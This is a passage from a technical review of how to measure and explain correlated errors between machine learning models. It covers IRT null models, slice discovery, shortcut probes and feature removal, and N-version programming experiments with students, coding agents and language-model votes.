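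The other reason is arithmetical. In the logistic version of IRT, without any penalty on the estimates, the best-fitting difficulty for a question is the one at which the predicted number of right answers equals the actual number. The residuals on each question therefore add up to zero across the models, and if some models did better than predicted, others must have done worse. If all $m$ models' residuals vary equally, the average residual correlation over all pairs has to be

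$$-\frac{1}{m-1}$$

which is −0.014 for 72 models. This would be true even if every model relied on the same shortcut. Jo and colleagues use a different curve and penalise large estimates, so it holds only approximately for their results. Still, a fall in the average correlation to about zero says little about whether the models are independent. The residuals can show only whether some pairs agree more than others do.

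### Changing which models take the test

The second experiment kept difficulty in the null model and varied the set of models. Jo and colleagues trained 57 small models to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, 15 were neural networks and two were logistic regressions. When the researchers estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the forests' errors looked unrelated, even though all 40 came from the same method. The estimated correlation among the forests rose as the researchers added the logistic regressions, the neural networks and finally 25 artificial models. Similarly, in HELM, OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when analyzed alone, but seemed correlated once the analysis included other developers' models.

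As an extreme example, suppose 40 identical models all fail on the same 10% of questions. A Rasch model fitted to these 40 will rate those questions as impossibly hard and the rest as trivially easy, so it predicts every answer exactly and leaves no residuals to correlate. If 40 more models are added that each fail on a different random 10%, about 55% of all 80 models fail on the questions that the identical models miss. Since all 80 have the same accuracy, the fitted chance of success on those questions is about 45% for each of them. The identical models all fall short of it on the same questions, so their residual correlation is 1.

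Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture, their term for excessive agreement between models, is hardest to measure where it is strongest. They also prove a result about how precisely the data determine the hidden abilities and difficulties. Let $h$ measure how much the models and questions vary in the direction in which they vary least. Then values that change the fitted probabilities by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ can differ from the best-fitting ones by at most

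$$\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{h}}$$

for some constant $C$, once equivalent ways of writing the same solution are set aside. If $h$ is a hundred times smaller, this limit is ten times wider. Very different accounts of which questions are hard may then fit almost equally well.

The choice of additional models affects the result, however. Each of the 25 artificial models had its own fixed chance of success on every question, averaging about 70% across the models. Jo and colleagues included them to illustrate a population for which no question is harder than another. But adding enough such models would make *any* group of competent models look correlated, even if the questions they missed were hard for good reason, because the artificial models would get those questions right as often as all the others. The rise in correlation after adding them is therefore not evidence that the forests share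 a fault. A better comparison would use models that succeed by a different method rather than by luck.

### An explanation that always fits

A null model might include many hidden properties besides difficulty. Jo and colleagues proved that a mixture of independent patterns can reproduce any pattern of joint errors. A short proof gives each possible pattern of right and wrong answers its own type of question. Two models have four possible patterns, the cells of a two-by-two table. If they fail together on 19 questions out of 1,000, those 19 become a type on which each model fails with probability 1. Each model's result is fixed within a type, so the models are trivially independent there.

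For $m$ models this takes at most $2^m$ types. With 72 models, that is more than 10<sup>21</sup>, so each of the 14,042 HELM questions could have its own type. The account would then fit perfectly without explaining the shared mistakes.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the earlier example where 1% of inputs contain a misleading negation. A null model with one level of difficulty for those inputs and another for the rest predicts the whole joint failure rate of 1.06%, so the residual correlation falls from 0.13 to zero. But both networks still fail on inputs with a negation because of the same cue, which the null model represents as difficulty.

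A null model between these extremes can still be informative. Jo and colleagues fitted versions of IRT that give each model up to 64 abilities, and the residual correlations shrank towards zero as the number of abilities grew. This is unsurprising for HELM, where 64 abilities is nearly one per model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes another extension of the Rasch model, which places models and questions in a common space. A model does better on questions near it than its overall ability would predict. Two models close together in that space will tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same distant questions. This could count as specialisation or as a shared fault, depending on what those questions have in common.

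With two abilities per model, the HELM models fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy. Jo and colleagues say this leaves the question open, because the HELM models may be too alike to reveal anything beyond one ability. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy and didn't match strengths in different subjects. The clusters did seem to match who had made the models and which family they belonged to. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture in the Hugging Face data.

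That conclusion fits Kim and colleagues' finding that two models from the same developer agree more when both are wrong. Difficulty is a poor explanation for this finding, since a question that is hard for all models should also raise agreement between models from different developers. Difficulty could more easily explain the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, because most of the mistakes that strong models still make may be on a small set of very hard questions. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both the study that reported the correlated errors and the one that challenged its baseline.

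### Hard for everyone, or hard for these models

A question can have a high estimated difficulty for at least two reasons. It may require an obscure fact or a long calculation, so that almost any system would struggle with it. Or it may contain a cue that misleads all the tested models, in which case the estimate just reflects their shared shortcut. Both cases can produce the same table of right and wrong answers.

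A question can be extremely hard for a group of classifiers but easy for people. All four of McCoy and colleagues' classifiers got the passive sentence pairs in the HANS test wrong, so an IRT analysis of their answers would rate those pairs as extremely hard. But linguists found HANS easy, so the pairs were hard only for classifiers that had learned to rely on word overlap.

So the explanation for why models agree depends largely on the choice of null model. Jo and colleagues recommend using theory to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement to treat as expected, then reporting results under several reasonable null models. A researcher who wants to know whether two developers' models agree more than the difficulty of the questions would explain should include difficulty in the null model. Someone looking for shortcuts shared across the whole field should leave it out, or at least estimate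 it from something other than the models being tested.

If both models fail on 1.06% of inputs, the second model is no help as a backup on those inputs, whether or not their difficulty explains the failures. Subtracting the expected joint failures would understate the risk for someone who relies on that backup.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports errors on estimation questions, measured in powers of ten. Across the 105 pairs formed by 15 models, the average correlation between errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme cases. It stayed between 0.60 and 0.69 after the researchers removed the general tendency of errors to depend on the size of the true answer. Combining all 15 models did not reduce their bias (a factor of 1.00), whereas 15 unrelated biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87. Models from the same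 family were not distinguishably more correlated than others, so picking one from each family would probably not have helped much. Pooling the models didn't remove the bias, whether the questions were truly hard or the models had learned the same misconceptions.

The cause of shared mistakes matters when replacing the backup model. A model trained on different data might help if the tested models share a shortcut, but another model won't help with questions that are hard for every available system.

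### Similar models without universal failure

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compare two common claims about machine learning. Under *monoculture*, many decision-makers' systems behave like a single model, so a person whom one rejects has no alternative. Under *multiplicity*, models with similar accuracy reach different decisions about the same person, so the outcome depends heavily on which model a decision-maker uses. They tested 50 language models, ranging from open models with a billion parameters to commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four prompt variations.

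The results gave some support to both claims. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's predictions.

These findings are compatible because any two models can often fail together even when all of them rarely do. Suppose 50 models each fail on a certain kind of input with probability 0.9, independently of one another. Any two of them fail together 81% of the time, but all 50 do so only 0.5% of the time. A shared fault of this kind is therefore a serious risk for a developer with one model and one backup, while a person who can apply to 50 places is fairly safe from it.

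### Evidence that could separate the two readings

Estimates of difficulty from people would help, because people are unlikely to share a shortcut that comes from a model's training data. Ordinary difficulty becomes a better explanation if people also struggle with the questions that models miss, while a shared shortcut becomes more likely if people find those questions easy, as the linguists did with HANS. But Jo and colleagues point out that the comparison depends on which people the researchers choose. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticises an earlier study for measuring agreement between models with one statistic and agreement between people with another, which makes it impossible to say which group agrees more.

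Models that work very differently from the tested ones could take the place of people, but more models of the same kind are less useful. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), for example, checks its IRT difficulties against the performance of several large language models. This can show that the estimates carry over to other language models, but those models may share the shortcut. The paper also compares its estimates with other measures of difficulty, which is closer to what is needed here.

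Translation offers another test, since translating questions should not change their order of difficulty if difficulty comes entirely from content. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that the order is only partly preserved. With the two-parameter version of IRT, the average rank correlation between languages was 0.47 for MMLU's exam-style questions and 0.48 for a set of mathematics problems. Within a language, estimates from two halves of the pool of models agreed strongly, so noise is not the main reason the order changes. Some of the difficulty that IRT measures therefore depends on how a question is put to these models. This need not indicate a shortcut, since a poor translation or a model's weak grasp of a language would have a similar effect.

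The most direct evidence comes from changing the suspected cue without changing the substance of the question. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, did this with the order of the answer options. He gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what a single skill would produce. He found one large group, which could have consisted of questions that required the same missing knowledge.

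Ali then moved the options to new letters without changing their wording. If missing knowledge linked the questions, the pattern should have stayed with the same questions. Instead it moved with the letter of the correct answer. Across the three new orders, the pattern's correlation was 0.60 to 0.64 with the pattern expected from the letter and −0.06 to 0.16 with the questions' original pattern. Much of the effect came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order.

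He also rescored the test so that a question counted as right only if the model got it right in all four orders. A model that guesses with a fixed preference among the letters passes with probability

$$p_A\,p_B\,p_C\,p_D \le \left(\tfrac14\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{256}$$

because the correct answer appears once at each letter. After this change, only a marginal excess remained. It was fragile, and Ali traced it mainly to two pairs of near-duplicate models, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one model from each pair made the excess disappear.

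Ali's test would probably miss a shortcut that affects only a few questions. In simulations, it detected a second skill covering 125 questions more than 90% of the time when that skill was as strong as the first, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as strong. Since his null model also estimates difficulty from the same 24 models, it would treat the effect of a cue that misled all of them equally as difficulty. The edit doesn't have this limitation. Rewording a sentence to remove the negation but keep its meaning should sharply reduce both models' failures if negation is a shortcut, but the models should keep failing if the inference itself is hard.

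## Finding the inputs and the feature behind a shared failure

A record of right and wrong answers shows that two models fail together, but not why. A tester can look for the reason in six steps:

1. Collect the inputs that both models get wrong.
2. Group them by what they have in common.
3. Name a property that might explain a group, such as "contains a negation".
4. Test both models on new inputs with that property.
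5. Edit the property and check whether both models change their answers.
6. Look for a matching feature inside each network.

These steps support different claims. A cue can be decodable from both networks without affecting any answer. It can also affect both networks' answers without making them fail on the same inputs.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Both networks represent the cue | A probe or a matched feature detects the cue in each network's activations |
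| The cue affects both models' answers | Answers change when the tester edits the cue, or removes the feature from the activations |
| The cue causes the joint failures | On the same inputs, both models recover without the cue and both fail with it, while neutral edits have much less effect |

### How many prompts it takes

In the earlier negation example, 1% of prompts contain a negation, and each model independently fails on 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 prompts, 100 contain a negation, and both models fail on about 81 of them. Both also fail on about 25 of the other 9,900. Someone who reads all 106 joint failures will probably notice the negations. They are harder to notice in either model's own list of failures, where only 90 of about 585 prompts contain one.

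With 500 prompts there is much less to go on:

| | 10,000 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a negation | 100 | 5 |
| Joint failures with a negation | 81 | 4 |
| Joint failures without one | 25 | 1 |
| 95% interval for the joint failure rate with a negation | 72% to 88% | 28% to 99% |

These are expected counts, and the intervals assume the tester observes exactly those numbers. About one in eight samples of 500 would contain two or fewer negations.

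Searching for a pattern makes small samples more misleading. Suppose five joint failures are scattered at random among 500 prompts, and a tester checks 1,000 unrelated properties, each found in five prompts. The chance that a given property covers at least two of the joint failures is only 0.08%, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 covers two or more is about 55%. Prompts with a property that covers two failures would have a joint failure rate of 40%, compared with 0.6% for all other prompts, purely by luck.

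To check whether the suspected property fits the failures only by coincidence, the tester can write 20 new prompts that have it. A real cue like the negation should produce about 16 joint failures, while a coincidental one will usually produce none. Twenty prompts are enough to tell the difference because they all have the property. Rerunning the original prompts wouldn't help, because the tester chose the property to fit them.

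### Grouping failures automatically

Researchers call the search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly *slice discovery*. An influential method is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built for images and medical recordings. It first converts each input into a vector, using a network trained to give similar vectors to an image and its description. It then fits a mixture model that divides the inputs into groups. A group $j$ contributes this much to the likelihood of an input with vector $z$, correct label $y$ and predicted label $\hat{y}$:

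$$P(j)\,P(z \mid j)\,P(y \mid j)^\gamma\,P(\hat{y} \mid j)^\gamma$$

Domino chooses the groups that make the dataset most probable. A higher $\gamma$ puts more weight on grouping inputs with the same kind of error, and a lower $\gamma$ puts more weight on grouping inputs that look alike. Domino then names each group with the phrase whose vector best matches what sets it apart.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they had created, each with a known failing group. They fitted the groups on one set of data and scored them on another to guard against the kind of luck described above. Domino found the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the group's exact name in 35%.

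Some of the planted groups came from a correlation between the label and another feature, which makes them the closest to a shortcut. On these groups, simply sorting inputs by their correct and predicted labels worked better than the more complex mixture model. If a classifier relies on sky to detect birds, its false alarms will mostly be pictures of sky without birds, so sorting by error type may already isolate the group. A tester with two models can likewise start by sorting the joint failures by the correct answer and each model's wrong answer.

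Domino groups the errors of one model. Adding a factor for a second model's prediction to its formula could let it group inputs on which both models make the same kind of error, but Eyuboglu and colleagues did not test this. They also warn that the method can miss important failures and give its users a false sense of security.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) aims to explain groups more reliably than earlier methods. It uses a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts a list of readable concepts from an image and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the label on misclassified images, then groups the images by the predicted values of those concepts. The paper scores each method by the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that belong to the known failing group. With one way of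 training the models, CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on four datasets, and Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86.

One of their examples shows that an obvious name for a group can be wrong. A classifier was trained on photographs in which land birds rarely appeared on water. But it classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain its errors. In one failing group, the classifier had also mispredicted the concept "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that label in the dataset were water birds, so the size and the background together pointed to the wrong answer. Two models that both fail on land birds on water may therefore be using different combinations of cues.

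CB-SLICE needs concept labels, and it explains only the bottleneck model. A tester who trains a bottleneck model to investigate two other networks would still have to check that the explanation holds for them. *GH-ESD* (2025) instead names groups in images by having a language model propose possible failure patterns, which it then checks against image regions and tests statistically.

For text, in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) ask a person to confirm whether selected examples belong to a group. They trained a classifier to recognise the group from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and asked about the examples on which it was least certain. For online comments in the category "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labelled examples out of 12,504. Groups with distinctive words, such as comments about women or Christians,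 were easier to learn. The groups were already defined, so the experiment shows how few labels a tester needs to recover a known kind of input, but not whether that kind of input explains the model's errors.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models directly. It represents each word by a vector for its context and the probabilities the two models gave it. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands, then finds recurring patterns. The method keeps a feature if the models' median probabilities differ enough, and another language model describes it. One feature was the conditional "were" in phrases like "if you were".

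Their method is designed to find places where one model does better than the other, because a second model could help there. To find shared failures, one could instead keep the features for which both models give the actual word a low probability. But this would mix shared shortcuts with ordinary difficulty, because some words, such as an unfamiliar surname, are hard for any model to predict.

### Finding suspects without an answer key

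Some methods can suggest candidates without correct answers. If two sentences mean different things but a model treats them as the same, it must be wrong about at least one. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used this idea to study CLIP, which many image generators used to turn a text prompt into a vector. Their system works in three stages:

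1. It compares all pairs of sentences in a collection and keeps the 150 with the most similar CLIP vectors, excluding pairs that a separate text model also considers similar.
2. A language model reads these pairs and describes general patterns, such as "ignores negation" or "confuses *few* and *many*".
3. A language model writes new pairs that fit each description, and the system checks whether CLIP treats those as alike too.

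The third stage tests the patterns on new inputs. With GPT-4, the system found 14 patterns, and for 12 of them at least half of the new pairs had nearly identical CLIP vectors. When the researchers prompted language models for patterns without including any pairs, the models produced only 2 of the 14, so the results did not come mainly from what the models had already learned about CLIP.

Tong and colleagues then tested 100 pairs from the system and 100 from a baseline that started with random pairs. They generated images for each pair with one of four image generators, chosen at random. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing where the pairs had come from. At least one image was wrong for 80% of the system's pairs and about 20% of the baseline's. The generators probably all used CLIP to process prompts, so a mistake in CLIP could cause errors in all of them.

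Sharing CLIP can't fully explain the failures, though. The researchers also gave 27 of their prompts to DeepFloyd, which uses a different text model called T5, and to DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary one, and reported failure rates of 70.8% and 69.3%. The prompts were examples from the original paper, and the researchers didn't compare them with ordinary prompts on the two systems, so the rates don't show how much of the failure came from the patterns. The search also found eight patterns in T5 itself, including confusion about pronouns, which it did not find in CLIP.

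To find a cue that misleads two models, a tester could keep only pairs of inputs that both models treat as alike. For example, a pair of sentences that differ only by a negation would be a candidate if both models gave the two sentences the same label.

Another option is to measure how similarly two networks represent each individual input. The CKA calculation produces two matrices, $K$ and $L$, which hold the similarities between inputs in each network. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, compare the two matrices one row at a time:

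$$\mathrm{PNKA}(i) = \frac{K_i \cdot L_i}{\lVert K_i\rVert\,\lVert L_i\rVert}$$

Here $K_i$ lists input $i$'s similarities to all inputs in one network, and $L_i$ does the same for the other. The score is 1 if the two lists are proportional. For example, suppose an input's similarities to three others are 2, 1 and 0 in one network. If they are 4, 2 and 0 in the other, the score from these three is 1. If they are instead 0, 1 and 2, the score is 0.2.

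Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The two networks in a pair were very similar overall, but on average 710 of the 10,000 test images had similarity scores below 0.85. The networks tended to disagree on low-scoring images, most of which were misclassified.

A low score is therefore a better sign of disagreement than of a shared shortcut. If two networks both wrongly place a sentence with a negation among the contradictions, its score may still be high. A tester who has found some joint failures could check whether the inputs containing the suspected cue score higher than the others. High scores would be weak evidence that the networks fail for the same reason, especially in the last hidden layer, where inputs that get the same answer tend to have similar representations. Kolling and colleagues tested only that layer.

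Features that occur together can also confound this check, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, so it should include negated sentences that are not contradictions.

### Editing the cue

If both models fail on new prompts with a negation, the negation may not be the cause, because those prompts may also be longer or have more complicated grammar. *FailureAtlas* (2025), a study of image generators, similarly argues that fixed test sets have uneven coverage and make it hard to isolate what causes a failure. Writing pairs of prompts that differ only in the suspected cue avoids much of this problem.

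The edits need a control because the tester selected prompts on which both models failed. Some of those failures happened by chance and will disappear after any change in wording. If each rewording gives both models a new, independent chance to fail at the same rates as before, a neutral rewording that keeps the negation would leave both models wrong on about 66 of the 81 joint failures. Removing the negation without changing the meaning would leave both wrong on almost none.

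The 25 joint failures without a negation show why the comparison is necessary. Each model fails on only 5% of prompts without a negation, so the two would almost never fail together again after a neutral rewording. A tester who tried only one edit on these prompts might think the edit had removed the cause.

A tester can also check the cue by adding it to prompts that both models got right. If the edit changes the correct answer, the tester must work out the new one. Inserting "no doubt" into a sentence, for example, adds a negative word without negating the statement. If the word "no" misleads both models, they should start to fail on the same prompts.

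The tester also has to record whether each model fails on each prompt. Suppose a cue makes one model fail on long prompts and the other fail on short ones. Removing the cue would improve both models' accuracy but would not reduce joint failures, because the cue never caused any.

### One cue that misled two language models

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained two language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted the same cues in both models' training data. In one version, most negative reviews were in capital letters and most positive ones in lower case. In another, most positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and most negative ones with "Speaker 2:".

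A third experiment used word overlap, the natural shortcut that misled BERT and ESIM on HANS. Singh varied how often high overlap went with the label "entailment" and low overlap with the other label in the training data. The table covers models trained on data where the cue matched the label in 99% of examples. It shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on test inputs where the cue matched the label than on inputs without that pattern.

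| Cue | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 51 | 39 |
| Speaker prefix | 30 | 15 |
| Word overlap | 15 | 11 |

All three cues affected both models' answers. In the capital-letter experiment, Llama's accuracy on unmodified reviews was 93.2% when trained without the cue and 49.0% when trained with it. Gemma's was 91.8% without the cue and 60.2% with it.

The unmodified reviews may have misled the models as well. The usual version of this dataset is entirely in lower case, and lower case was the cue for "positive". A model that used only letter case would call every review positive and be right about half the time, which fits Llama's result. If both models did this, they would fail together on the negative reviews. But Singh reports only each model's accuracy separately, which is compatible with any joint failure rate from zero to 39.8%. The study also does not show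 that the released models had these shortcuts before fine-tuning.

Singh then looked inside the models. At each layer, one linear probe predicted the correct label and another predicted the cue. A probe has a weight for each dimension of the activations, and together these weights form a direction. The study calls the overlap between the two directions *correlation-dependent representational entanglement* (CDRE):

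$$\mathrm{CDRE} = |\cos(w_c, w_s)|$$

where $w_c$ is the direction for the correct label (the concept) and $w_s$ is the direction for the shortcut. In a comparison of training methods, the final CDRE for capital letters was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. For the speaker prefix it was below 0.01 in both, even though probes could detect the prefix almost perfectly. Singh concludes that a shortcut does most harm when its direction aligns with the concept's.

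Llama was 30 points less accurate without the speaker prefix in the first experiment, so the prefix clearly affected its answers, and by more than word overlap did. A low CDRE doesn't show that a cue is harmless, because a model can use two directions that are at right angles. For example, if a model's output is the sum of a concept score and a shortcut score, removing the shortcut changes the output even when CDRE is zero. The probes for the film reviews were also trained on only 100 examples, far fewer than the number of dimensions in a layer, so their directions may be imprecise.

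Singh also trained the models with a penalty that discouraged alignment between the two directions. The penalty improved accuracy without the cue when the cue was capital letters or word overlap, but not when it was the speaker prefix. These improvements may be unreliable because all four were exactly 10.0 percentage points, across two models and two tasks. The main results also used only one random seed, and the plots meant to show other seeds are labeled "illustrative".

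### Matching and removing features

Probes can detect only cues that someone has labeled. A sparse autoencoder can suggest features without labels, and researchers can then look for corresponding features in two networks. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies this approach to language models. A simple way to match features is to run both models on the same text, record where each feature is active, and pair the features whose activity is most strongly correlated.

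Matching individual features avoids some of the dilution that affects a score for a whole layer. Suppose one feature in each network is active on 95 of the 100 prompts with a negation and on 20 of the other 9,900. If the two features are active independently of each other within each group of prompts, their correlation is 0.78, whatever the rest of the layers represent.

Rare features can also match by luck in a small sample. Suppose a feature is active on five of 500 prompts, and the other network has 3,000 unrelated features that are each active on five. There is about a 91% chance that at least one of the 3,000 shares two or more active prompts with the first feature, which would give the pair a correlation of about 0.39 or higher. So a match needs to be confirmed on new text, just as a group of joint failures does.

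Even a reliable match shows only that both networks represent the cue. Researchers can test whether the cue affects the networks' answers by removing the feature from each network and running the rest as before. Usama and Chang did something similar with directions that predicted whether a language model would answer correctly, and few answers changed.

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) did this for a known shortcut in two image classifiers. The cue was a coloured patch (here called a bandage) that appeared beside many benign lesions but almost no malignant ones, as in Le and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each classifier's last hidden layer and found the features most correlated with the presence of a bandage. They then set the top 1% of features to zero, converted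 the result back into ordinary activations, and passed it to the unchanged final layer.

The table shows accuracy on malignant images with a bandage, using 25 labelled images from each combination of diagnosis and bandage to choose the features:

| Classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% |
| ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% |

If both classifiers saw the same test images, these accuracies are enough to show that joint failures became less common. Before the change, their error rates were 61.4% and 66.5%, so they must have failed together on at least 27.9% of the images. Afterwards, ResNet50 was wrong on 25.1%, so the joint failure rate was at most 25.1%.

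This is fairly direct evidence that something in the removed features contributed to the shared failures, but the bandages might not have been the only thing responsible. In a test of ResNet50 on the bird photographs, accuracy stayed about the same as the researchers removed more features, until more than 70% were gone. Removing many different sets of features may therefore give a similar improvement. Passing activations through the autoencoder could also change the answers by itself. Running the autoencoder with no features removed, and again with a random 1% removed, would help separate these explanations.

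## What a second model adds in practice

Eckhardt and Lee analysed *N-version programming*, the practice of taking a majority vote among separately written programs. Early estimates of its reliability assumed that the programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

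### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The program reads radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs, and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

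Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. That was about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

Some of the closest pairs came from different universities. The last three columns of this table follow from the published failure counts.

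| First program | Second program | Joint failures | Expected if independent | First program's failures that the second repeats | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8 (323 failures) | No. 20 (936 failures) | 323 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.59 |
| No. 25 (97 failures) | No. 3 (2,297 failures) | 94 | 0.2 | 97% | 0.20 |
| No. 20 (936 failures) | No. 3 (2,297 failures) | 325 | 2.1 | 35% | 0.22 |

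The last two pairs have nearly the same error correlation, but program 3 would be almost useless as a backup for program 25 and would catch about two thirds of program 20's failures.

Programs could also share a mistake but rarely fail together. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it caused joint failures on only eight inputs. Another mistake, forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program failed on all 37 of those inputs.

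Some programs also failed together because different mistakes, in apparently unrelated parts of the code, happened to affect the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults in more detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

### The argument over method

Algirdas Avizienis, who had co-invented N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was badly run. They said the student programmers had followed no proper development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later experiment, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

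Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this was a count of faults, and that the published papers on the later experiment didn't test whether failures were independent. That experiment's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left its programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson cited a NASA-led experiment too, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs and a development method close to the critics' own, and it also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

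A stronger objection was that a majority vote produces a wrong answer only if most of the programs make the same error. If their wrong answers differ, there is no majority, and the system can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed. Which definition of failure is right depends on what the system can do when its programs disagree. Their 1986 paper describes a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red whenever its two programs disagree, so only identical errors are dangerous there. A system that must keep producing answers can't stop safely in this way.

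Despite what the dispute suggests, they never claimed that voting was useless. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single program. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. In an earlier experiment by the critics' group, a vote among three reduced it only from 27% to 20%, on a small set of inputs that may have been chosen for difficulty.

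The gap matters most to someone who needs extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion hours that American regulators expect of critical aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. A million random inputs with no joint failures would still be compatible with a true joint failure rate of three in a million.

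### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce and that people have started experimenting with many versions again. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* tested 23 models on Knight and Leveson's specification, across five agent systems such as Claude Code and Codex. Each model wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs.

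Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, yet a circle of radius 5 can contain all three. The agents' method works whenever the triangle has no obtuse angle, which helps explain how so many faulty programs passed their acceptance tests.

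Changing the programming language or the agent did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 did.

The published totals fit a group of 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 inputs. A three-program vote then fails on all 419 if at least two of its members belong to the group, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios. The average number of failures per trio would be

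$$419 \times \frac{5{,}406}{17{,}296} \approx 131$$

The measured average was 130.99, compared with 387 for a single program. Voting removed most of the unshared errors, including those of one very bad program that accounted for more than half of all failures. But it did little about the shared mistake. On those 419 inputs, a randomly chosen program failed 37.5% of the time and a trio 31%.

The experiment found 3.7 times as many joint failures as independent failures would produce, compared with about ten times in 1986, but this doesn't show that agents are more independent than students. An input counts as one joint failure whether two programs fail on it or eighteen, so the ratio tends to drop as more programs with the same mistake are added. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, the ratio was 155.

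*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* concludes that the approach is a useful engineering strategy, and 68% of the trios had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. But every Codex program that passed the acceptance tests also had no failures. Choosing a better agent would have helped more than voting, although a developer could have known that only by testing the programs against a reference. The experiment also covers only one specification, with one program per combination of agent, model and language.

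### A vote among fifteen language models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions and took the majority answer to each.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
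| At least one model right | 98.4% |

They conclude that majority voting does not help because the models fail together. The vote was in fact better than 11 of the 15 models, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from it. It did lose to the best model, but that alone doesn't prove that the errors are correlated. Suppose three models are right 95%, 60% and 60% of the time and fail independently. At least two of them are right with probability

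$$0.95 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.816$$

The two weak models often outvote the strong one because an equally weighted vote doesn't account for how much better the strong one is.

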